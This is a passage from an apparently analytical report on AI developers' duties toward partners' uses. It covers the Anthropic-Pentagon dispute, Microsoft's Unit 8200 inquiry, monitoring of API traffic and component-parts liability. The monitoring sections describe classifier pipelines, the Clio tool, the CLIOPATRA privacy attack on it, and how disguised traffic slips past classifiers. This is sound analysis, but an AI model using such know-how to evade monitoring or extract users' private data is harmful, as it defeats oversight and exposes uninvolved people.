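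Refusing to sell something is different from vetoing its use. Anthropic did not try to stop the department from building autonomous weapons with another company's model, and Hegseth said that he had many vendors to choose from. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs. A supplier comes closer to having a veto when there is no substitute, or when its product is so deeply embedded that removing it would take months. Claude was already built into contractors' systems, which gave the department good reason to demand an orderly transition but did not entitle it to unlimited use.

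Anthropic's best argument was that it knew what Claude could not do reliably. This supports the ban on lethal autonomous warfare much better than the ban on surveillance. A developer sees its model fail across a wide range of tasks and may recognise a weakness that military testers have not thought to look for. The department knows more about combat, but it cannot predict from that knowledge how a model will behave when the camera image is poor or the model's instructions conflict. The people who would suffer from a mistake, including civilians, have no say in the contract.

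Still, a claim about reliability should be testable. A developer that makes one should show the department the failures it is based on and say what results would change its mind. It should also repeat the tests for each new model, because the appropriate limit may change between versions. If the department wanted to go ahead after seeing the evidence, the developer could reasonably decline to supply the model for that purpose. The government would still decide whether the country should have such weapons.

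The surveillance ban depended more on a political judgement. Anthropic may well have been right that the law had not kept up with AI, but building a model does not make a company an authority on how much surveillance Americans should accept. Congress and the courts are better placed to decide that. Anthropic was better qualified to warn that Claude might gather more than its user intended, because that concerned the model's behaviour. Like any supplier, the company could also refuse to take part in something it considered wrong, without claiming special expertise.

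The government can therefore insist on setting military policy without punishing a supplier that turns down the work; ending the contract would have been enough. The designation went further and may make the military less safe, because it gives other developers a reason to keep quiet about their models' weaknesses. A company that finds its model confuses ambulances with military trucks should be able to tell the department without fear of losing all its defence customers.

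## Microsoft and Unit 8200: investigating a customer without reading its data

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude because the model ran on a closed network. Microsoft's obstacle was its own privacy commitments. In August 2025, reporters revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recordings were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres, but the commitments kept the company from opening them, so it searched its own accounts, documents and emails. Within seven weeks it had switched off some of the unit's services. The unit had bought storage and AI tools that Microsoft sells to many customers, so this was not a case of a partner adapting a model. But like a developer with a worrying partner, Microsoft had to find out what the customer was doing with its technology.

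### The review that found no misuse

In January 2025 the Guardian and other outlets reported that Israel's military had relied on Microsoft technology during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. After interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 May that it had found "no evidence to date" that its cloud and AI technologies had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It also found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

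Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did in clouds run by other companies, so its reviews covered neither. The caveat was fair, but it does not explain what the reviewers missed, because the archive that reporters described less than three months later was on servers that Microsoft ran itself.

The statement also shows that Microsoft could assess sensitive uses one at a time. When it gave the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, it approved some requests and refused others.

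### The phone-call archive

The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. The unit then got a segregated area within Azure, where it began storing calls from Gaza and the West Bank in 2022.

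+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and that Azure gave it room to store the calls of millions. The unit typically kept calls for about a month, so officers could go back and listen to the calls of someone who had only just attracted their interest.

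The leaked files suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to units other than Unit 8200. Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped the military prepare airstrikes, while several sources said it had prevented attacks on Israelis. Outsiders cannot check either claim because the sources are anonymous and the operations are secret.

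Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance. By its account, Nadella joined the meeting for only the last 10 minutes, nobody discussed what the data contained, and the company worked with the unit on cybersecurity. But according to internal records seen by the Guardian, Nadella supported gradually moving up to 70% of the unit's data to Azure. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, apparently spoke only of "sensitive workloads", though the documents suggest Microsoft engineers understood that these would include audio files.

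In a statement sent to +972 Magazine after publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the defence ministry with cloud and AI services.

### What business records can establish

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate with help from technical consultants. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the investigators had examined records including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers and consultants looked at the ministry's content.

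A supplier can learn a good deal this way, but each type of record has gaps.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage accounts and bills | How much data a customer keeps, in which country and under which account | Whether the files are phone calls, drone video or ordinary backups |
| Consumption of AI services | Which tools the customer uses, such as translation, and how heavily | Whose words it translates and what it does with the results |
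| Emails and meeting notes | What the customer told the supplier's staff about its plans | Anything the customer hid or the staff did not write down |

None of these records would show which calls an officer played or whether an airstrike followed. Correspondence comes closest to showing a customer's purpose, but people who work on secret projects are careful about what they write. Microsoft's engineers, for example, were told not to mention Unit 8200 by name.

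One advantage of business records over content is that the customer cannot remove them. According to Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a syndicated Guardian report, the unit appears to have moved the archive, which held as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Covington might have found little there even if Microsoft had let it look, but the accounts for earlier months would still have shown how much storage the ministry had used.

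Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Some news coverage went further than Smith did. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) said the review had determined that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. The Guardian's sources did say, however, that Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms. Microsoft's evidence supported the parts of the story that it could check against its own records, and the rest came from the reporters' sources.

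Smith defended the method by saying that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that it protects its customers' privacy. In this case the two principles conflicted. Microsoft's promise not to read customers' data protected the ministry, while the Palestinians whose calls were in the archive had no contract with Microsoft and no say in the matter. Still, a hospital or a bank would have good reason to avoid a cloud company that opened its customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation.

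Microsoft says in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This at least put the question to the people who knew the answer. Even if a supplier cannot prove a breach, it can decline to continue until the customer explains itself. Microsoft could have gone further by asking the ministry to let an independent auditor with a security clearance examine a sample of the files, and suspending the services if it refused.

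The developer in the warehouse example could have used the same approach. When the partner's software only drafted schedules, it would have sent a batch of requests each evening. Once the model was steering forklifts, requests would have arrived every few seconds throughout the working day. The developer could have seen the change in its usage figures without reading any prompts. It would not have known whether the model was driving forklifts or answering customers' questions, but it would have had good reason to ask the partner.

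### A partial suspension

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and kept the rest of its business with the ministry. Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper, reported that Unit 8200 lost access to Microsoft's large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, but that Microsoft remained a key supplier to the military. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel also continued.

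Cutting off only the suspect services spares uses that nobody has complained about, some of which protect civilians. But a large customer may be able to move the forbidden work to another account. Microsoft could look for a sudden increase in storage in the customer's other accounts, though it could not confirm what the new files were without opening them. Smith said Microsoft had discussed with the ministry how to ensure compliance, but he did not describe the steps.

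The suspension probably came too late to stop the unit from moving the archive. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. Microsoft could have prevented the move by freezing the storage on 6 August, but that would have cut an intelligence agency off from its files based on a newspaper article. Microsoft investigated first, which gave the unit time to leave. A supplier could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance with its customers on a short freeze on deletions and transfers while it investigates a serious allegation, though an intelligence agency might well refuse such a term.

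Campaigners welcomed the decision but said Microsoft should go further. Amnesty International (2025) asked the company to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group led by current and former Microsoft workers, called the step "significant and unprecedented". But in comments quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the group said Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit".

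Employees had been pressing Microsoft for months. One interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May, and in August workers and activists set up an encampment at its headquarters. In July, sixty investors asked the company to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. A year after the encampment, its organisers were still calling for a complete break with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

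### Why reporters knew more than the reviewers

Smith thanked the Guardian and said that its reports drew partly on outside sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The intelligence officers were such sources. They could describe what was in the archive and how they used it, which a review of Microsoft's bills would not have shown.

But the reporters also had Microsoft's own documents and sources inside the company. Nobody needed to listen to a call to learn that a surveillance agency planned to store large numbers of audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," one source said. Privacy therefore only partly explains why the first review found nothing. Its interviewers may have spoken to the wrong people or asked mainly about attacks in Gaza, or the employees who knew may have kept quiet.

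Some evidence supports the last possibility. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Microsoft had sent investigators to its Israeli office over claims that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The investigators also looked at other military units and reportedly found further patterns of use that Microsoft considered violations. The head of the office, Alon Haimovich, and several managers responsible for governance left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office.

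Microsoft did not confirm that these events were connected. The National (2026) quotes Microsoft's announcement that Haimovich was "stepping down", which praised the subsidiary's growth under his leadership. The digital rights group EFF had just joined Amnesty and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. It objected that the public should not have to infer a link between Haimovich's departure and the investigation.

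### The end of the inquiry and the move to competitors

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. When it hired Covington, the company promised to publish the factual findings, but its summary adds almost nothing to what Smith had said the previous September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that the contents of the files and their military use remain unexplained, and that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft could have published the storage volumes, the dates and the AI services involved without revealing anything from the files.

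The summary lists five areas for improvement: checks before national security contracts, oversight of employees' security clearances, periodic reviews of policies and how they apply, guidance for staff, and ways for employees to raise concerns. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously. These measures make sense if the main problem was that people in one office knew things that headquarters did not. Oversight of clearances matters because an employee with access to another government's secrets may be unable to share them with headquarters. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, note that the changes cover clearances issued by foreign governments. However, reporting anonymously does not exempt employees from secrecy laws, and none of the five measures gives journalists or the people under surveillance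 a formal way to submit evidence.

Globes reported in May that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry and Microsoft both reportedly wanted to renew their contract at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale. Amazon and Google are also believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel their agreements with Israel unilaterally. If so, Microsoft's intervention may have helped push sensitive work towards suppliers with less freedom to intervene, though that does not mean Microsoft should have kept storing the calls.

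On 7 December 2026 two advocacy groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, brought new allegations to the Dutch data protection authority. They asked it to investigate Microsoft's role in Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups rely on internal Microsoft records supplied by a whistleblower and independently reviewed by Amnesty's Security Lab. The groups say technical logs show that servers in the Dutch town of Middenmeer handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication. The regulator has yet to test these claims. If the logs are genuine, Microsoft already had records from which it could identify the app its servers were supporting, without reading any user's permit request.

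## What monitoring partners' traffic catches and what it costs in privacy

Microsoft had promised not to open Unit 8200's files, so it investigated the unit through bills and emails. Companies that run AI models promise less privacy for most API traffic. Their software checks it, and their staff sometimes read it. Monitoring content can reveal rule violations that would never show up in a bill, but it also exposes the words of many people who have broken no rules.

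### From a flag to a decision about an account

Microsoft describes how it monitors use of the models it hosts on Azure. Classifiers check prompts and answers in real time and can block harmful content. Another system looks for patterns across a customer's requests, giving more weight to frequent or severe flags and to signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. If the pattern looks suspicious, an AI model may review a sample of the prompts and answers without storing them.

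When the AI reviewer's confidence is too low, a Microsoft employee may read the flagged text. The employee needs a manager's approval, works on a specially secured computer and looks up individual requests by their ID. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses employees based there.

If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. If the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, the customer may not get that chance.

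At Anthropic too, people normally read only what automated systems have flagged. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits this reading to a small group of approved reviewers. Each time they open a customer's content, a log they cannot alter records the access.

### Why most flags are false

Human review comes last because classifiers flag far too much for people to read. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which break the rules, and its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag about 10,000 innocent requests and 95 that break the rules, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

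Suppose the developer adds a second filter, perhaps a slower and more capable model, that keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Breaches | Innocent requests | Share that are breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second filter | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

At five minutes per flag, the developer would need more than 100 full-time reviewers to read everything the classifier flagged. With the second filter, it would need two. The filter also protects privacy, because reviewers would read about 100 innocent requests a day instead of 10,000. But the developer would miss about 14 of the 100 breaches instead of 5.

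The second filter helps this much only if it rarely repeats the first one's mistakes. If the two models tend to wrongly flag the same requests, the second might keep 10% of the false flags. Reviewers would then read about 1,000 innocent requests a day, and only 8% of the flags they saw would be correct.

Counting flags by account can help. A customer that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day should get about one false flag a day, so 30 in one day would be hard to explain by chance if false flags were spread evenly. In practice they are not. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A partner that sells CV-writing software might therefore collect flags every day without doing anything wrong.

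### How Clio looks for patterns

The researchers found these errors with Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A small AI model reads each conversation and extracts features such as its language and topic, leaving out private details. A request to move a named worker's shift because of her operation might become "rearrange a staff schedule".
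2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre, recalculates the centres and repeats.
3. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
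5. A final model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category such as writing assistance and work down to a narrower one. The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, analysing 10 million conversations a day would cost about $4,900 a day, which a large developer could easily afford.

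In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics, Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful topics. The lower score may be partly due to the test itself, because some of the harmful topics overlapped and the model that wrote the conversations was sometimes evasive. When people checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations, they judged 98% of the summaries accurate for conversations that safety systems had flagged and 93% for randomly chosen ones.

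In the privacy test, an AI auditor rated 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a specific small group. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and the auditor found no such information in the final descriptions. The auditor correctly rated about 98% of 1,237 test examples, so it may have missed a few cases.

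These privacy results apply only to Clio as a research tool. When Anthropic uses Clio to catch misuse, it keeps the small clusters, skips the final check and can trace the results back to accounts. Anthropic's assurance to customers that Clio never analyses a specific person's or customer's behaviour can therefore be true only of the research version. Anthropic also runs Clio on some of its API traffic for safety investigations. It lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results and excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

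The safety version is much more intrusive, but it could find a partner like the warehouse company. The research version would discard a cluster that came from a single account, whereas the safety version might show thousands of requests to route vehicles, all from a customer that had signed up to draft schedules.

Clio has already revealed abuse that could not be seen in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but Anthropic's staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together, and banned them. Clio also exposed gaps in the classifiers, which had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treated Clio's results as leads to investigate, and Anthropic did not use them to ban anyone automatically.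 They also warned that Clio is no use for finding a single extreme request, since it looks for patterns.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, it let three outside research institutions run their own studies with the tool, and later released the summaries they had received. It also commissioned a privacy audit, in which outside testers could not identify any user.

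Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got less reassuring results in *CLIOPATRA*. They set up their own copy of Clio and planted specially written chats among artificial medical chats to try to extract private information from them. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and the histories they extracted were almost always correct. Clio's final privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

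Annamalai and colleagues did not attack Anthropic's live system, and their attack worked on fewer chats when Clio had more data to process. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee, meaning a mathematical limit on how much the results can reveal about any one person. Clio's designers had found such guarantees difficult to apply to written descriptions.

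The attack works only if the attacker can see Clio's descriptions, so publishing them for research is riskier than showing them to a few safety staff. In safety work, the main privacy drawback is that those staff can link a description to a customer's account.

### How long companies keep the traffic

Developers have to store traffic to find patterns in it. Someone probing a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slightly different prompts, hoping one will work. A partner's gradual move from scheduling to driving might also become clear only over several weeks. The table shows how long the companies store traffic and which customers can avoid having theirs stored.

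| Service | Default storage | Who can avoid it | What checks remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Customers that OpenAI approves | Automated checks |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | At least 30 days | Eligible customers, for a limited time | Real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems |
| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | At least 30 days | Nobody, under the standard policy | Not applicable |
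| Models that Microsoft hosts on Azure | Up to 30 days, as of early 2025 | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Automated checks |

All three companies can keep some data longer, for example when the law requires it. Anthropic's other models stay under each customer's existing agreement.

Some of the strongest models of 2026 are still available with zero data retention, but on very different terms. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) commits the company to continue offering this option for its most advanced models, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company keeps for human review.

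OpenAI can also withdraw the option from particular customers for particular models if it tells them in writing beforehand. It may then keep encrypted logs that its staff can review only if the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for fine-tuning, so a partner that retrains a model on OpenAI's servers leaves some records there.

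In June 2026, Anthropic required data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform. By November it had relaxed the rule for some customers, who can use the Fable models with zero data retention until a new monitoring system is ready. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the exception applies to these customers' own internal business applications. Makers of certain products built on Claude may also offer the option to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic.

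On Azure, Microsoft may set stricter criteria for exempting customers from human review when they use some advanced models. It warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without that review. If automated checks find severe or repeated abuse by an exempt customer, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review to reduce their risk of losing access.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to detect patterns without letting their own staff see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. Either the customer stores the traffic, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Automated systems search the traffic for misuse, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the suspected problem. The customer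 can share the content if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. It lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the alerts go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them.

This difference matters when the partner itself is the problem. A bank would probably act on an alert that its login details had been stolen. But the warehouse partner's managers approved the forklift project, so they would learn nothing new from an alert sent only to them. OpenAI's signal would at least reach a company that could question the managers. Neither company designed its system mainly to detect repurposing. Anthropic's screens for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities,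 and for stolen credentials.

### Who bears the privacy cost

A partner's prompts often contain its customers' data and the instructions that make its product work. The partner may be reluctant to show these to a developer that sells a competing product, as OpenAI did while supplying Cursor. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission, but an employee could still learn a trade secret by reading it. Anthropic offers eligible customers a record of when its staff access their data, which gives them some way to check whether staff follow the rules.

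The partner can weigh this risk against the benefits of using the model, but its end users often cannot. If a shift manager types that a worker needs Thursday off for chemotherapy, the worker's illness may be recorded in the logs of a company that neither of them has dealt with. The worker has not accepted any terms and may not know that the warehouse uses AI.

Monitoring can also discourage legitimate use. Many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Some must restrict who sees privileged legal material or drug safety reports. One customer said keeping the data in its own environment would let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. Anthropic published that comment to promote its product, but the complaint is plausible, since Anthropic changed its policy in response. Individual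 users may also hold back, for example by not asking an employer's chatbot about a health problem, though this is much harder to measure.

Stored logs create a further risk because courts can demand them. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs as possible evidence in a copyright infringement suit that The New York Times and other plaintiffs had brought against it. The order covered ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted and API traffic that OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days. It did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

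The people whose conversations OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the lawsuit. A developer can therefore keep its promise to delete data only if the law allows it. Keeping the logs with the customer would not remove this risk, since a court could order the customer to hand them over. But logs can also help people who have been harmed. The injured delivery driver might need a record of the commands the model sent to the forklift. Without one from either the developer or the partner, the driver would find it much harder to prove what went wrong.

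### Controllers and processors in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties according to who makes the decisions. A controller decides why and how to use personal data (information about an identifiable person). A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. The warehouse operator would normally be the controller of its workers' data, and the software partner would be its processor. The developer would be a further processor, brought in by the partner.

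The partner needs the operator's authorisation to bring in the developer, and must bind the developer by contract to the same data protection duties. Each additional company in the chain therefore creates more work. Anthropic's customers told it that they would have to notify all their own customers and update contracts before letting another company store their data.

Monitoring makes the developer's role under the GDPR less clear. Microsoft describes itself as the processor for prompts and answers when it hosts other developers' models through its serverless API. That description fits a company that simply runs a model when the customer asks, but a developer that reads traffic to enforce its own usage policy is arguably pursuing its own purpose. A processor that decides the purpose and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, even if the contract calls it a processor.

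The developer would then need its own legal basis, most likely a legitimate interest in preventing harm. It would have to show that the monitoring was necessary and that people's rights did not outweigh this interest. It would also normally have to tell the people concerned, including the worker whose illness appeared in the logs, unless this was impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

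Companies can try to avoid this result by having customers instruct them to do the monitoring. For example, when customers agreed to share their data to use Fable 5, AWS described them as "explicitly acknowledging instructing us to retain and share data". But a customer that has to give this instruction to get the model has not really decided how the monitoring works, so a regulator might disregard the wording.

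Whichever role the developer has, the GDPR's principles require companies to use no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. These principles allow monitoring, but filtering data before human review fits them better than letting staff browse it freely. They also raise the question of why developers keep data for 30 days rather than 10 or 60. Anthropic's argument that some attacks become visible only across many requests justifies storing data for some time, but not the choice of 30 days.

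### What the traffic leaves out

A developer can learn little from requests about what happens after the model answers, as Anthropic found when it studied tool calls. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's fundamental limitations. The text may be enough to establish a breach when a chatbot gives advice on forbidden subjects, but the danger from a machine may depend on how fast it turns, whether its brakes work or how long the model's answer takes to arrive.

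The classifier in the invented example catches 95% of breaches, but it might catch none of the forklift partner's. Developers train classifiers to recognise harmful content, and an instruction to collect a pallet contains none. The text might not even mention a vehicle. The partner's software could ask the model to choose from a list of numbered options, then turn the answer "4" into a movement. Someone reading the logs would see a long series of numbers.

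The developer could learn more if the machine reported some information. Anthropic is previewing a Model Hardware Standard with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. It is a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices. A specification of this kind could require each device to identify itself and report whether its emergency stop works, but a partner that wanted to hide its forklifts could ignore the requirement.

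The contract could require the partner to tell the developer about collisions and near misses. If the partner were honest, the developer would learn more about the forklifts' safety from these reports than it could from the prompts, and nobody would have to read what the shift manager types about her staff.

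## Google and Character.AI: when US law holds a component supplier liable

A developer that reads its partners' traffic, or asks them to report accidents, may learn something that an injured person's lawyer can later use against it. How serious this risk is depends on product liability law, which in the United States comes mostly from state courts. (EU law has its own rules for component makers.) Over decades, US courts have developed a rule for when the maker of a part is liable for harm caused by someone else's finished product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida applied that rule to a large language model in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google.

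### The component-parts rule

The standard version of the rule is section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. A Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not a statute, but courts often adopt its wording. Under section 5, the supplier of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

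- The part is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), after finding that every court to consider such a rule had accepted it. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses in a microwave oven factory. Komatsu had fitted each press with a light curtain, which stopped the line if anything broke an infrared beam. But the layout put an unloading robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain off. When Davis reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed his hand.

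Another company had drawn the layout to the factory owner's specifications. A federal court ruled for Komatsu because the presses were safe when they left Komatsu's factory. An appeals court then asked Tennessee's judges whether state law excused a supplier on that ground. The case resembles Uber switching off Volvo's emergency braking, except that Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to do so.

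According to the Restatement's official comments, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part specifically for the finished product, helps modify the product to accept the part, or plays a large role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications does not count, and giving technical services or advice about the part is not enough by itself. An AI developer that answers a partner's support questions is therefore probably safe, but it may be liable if its engineers help redesign the forklift software around the model.

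According to the comments, it would be "unjust and inefficient" to make a supplier pay merely because a buyer used a sound part badly. The supplier would have to learn enough about each buyer's business to review decisions for which the buyer is already responsible. This reasoning fits the warehouse partner, which knows that aisle seven crosses a footpath. It fits AI less well in another respect, because a partner cannot easily discover the weaknesses of a model that the developer has spent months testing, whereas a factory can inspect a press before installing it.

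### Teflon in jaw implants

A hard case for the rule arose when DuPont, the maker of Teflon, supplied a customer whose plans it had reason to doubt. In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, a researcher at a Houston hospital, invented an implant material made partly of Teflon. He founded Vitek, which used the material in jaw joint implants.

DuPont learned of Homsy's medical plans in 1967. It wrote to the hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical use, and that published studies had found Teflon implants tended to disintegrate in weight-bearing joints. It also made the hospital sign a disclaimer promising to rely on its own medical and legal judgement. Homsy replied that later research had solved the problem, and DuPont filled the order. It made him sign a similar statement in 1977. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the jaw implants in 1983, but by the end of the decade the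 Teflon film in them was breaking into particles. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989 because it feared lawsuits, and the FDA ordered the implants off the market in January 1991.

Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled against them in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), which combined about 280 cases. The majority reasoned that Teflon film was safe for many purposes, such as pipe insulation and solar collectors, and that Vitek had made the mistake of using it in jaw implants. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials, and DuPont had no control over the design. It therefore had no duty to warn the patients, even if it could have foreseen the danger.

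One judge dissented, arguing that the rule protects suppliers because they generally do not know what buyers will do with their parts, whereas DuPont knew both the use and the risk. He would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have stopped selling or given better warnings. His argument is strong because nobody was asking DuPont to research every possible use of Teflon. But DuPont's knowledge was less certain than he implied. Homsy had answered its concerns in detail, and two FDA advisory committees had considered his material safe and effective.

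DuPont warned its customer and eventually stopped supplying it, as an AI developer might, but it took 22 years from its first letter to stop. In the majority's view, DuPont had no duty to the patients to do either.

The developer in the warehouse example could use the same defence. Its model was suitable for many tasks, including the scheduling it was licensed for, and the partner chose to use it to direct forklifts. But the model controls where each truck goes, whereas the Teflon was an inert layer in someone else's design, so a court might find it harder to treat the model as a minor ingredient.

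The developer's tests could also weaken its defence. Suppose it knew that the model mixes up locations when it tracks more than a dozen moving objects, and never told the partner. California also follows the component-parts rule, and the court opinions quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* treat a missing warning as one kind of defect in the part itself. DuPont had passed on the unfavourable findings about Teflon. A developer can do the same by giving every partner a list of known weaknesses, without finding out what each is building.

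### The Navy's asbestos and the duty to warn

The US Supreme Court considered a different kind of supplier in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Five companies had made pumps, turbines and other equipment for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended, but the companies delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans who had served on the ships developed cancer and died. Their families sued the companies for failing to warn about the asbestos.

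The Court rejected two simpler rules. One would have made a company liable whenever it could foresee that someone would combine its product with a dangerous part. The Court thought this would force companies to imagine every possible combination and would bury users in warnings. The other, known as the bare-metal defence, would have protected any company that had not supplied the dangerous part itself, even if its product could not work without one. By six votes to three, the Court held that a manufacturer must warn when three conditions are met:

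1. **Its product requires the added part.** It is not enough that buyers often use the two together. The condition also covers a manufacturer that tells buyers to add the part, one whose product would be useless without it, and one that fits a part it knows buyers will have to replace with a similar one.
2. **It knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses.**
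3. **It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.**

This test governs only maritime law, which has traditionally given sailors special protection. Courts on land may follow it but do not have to.

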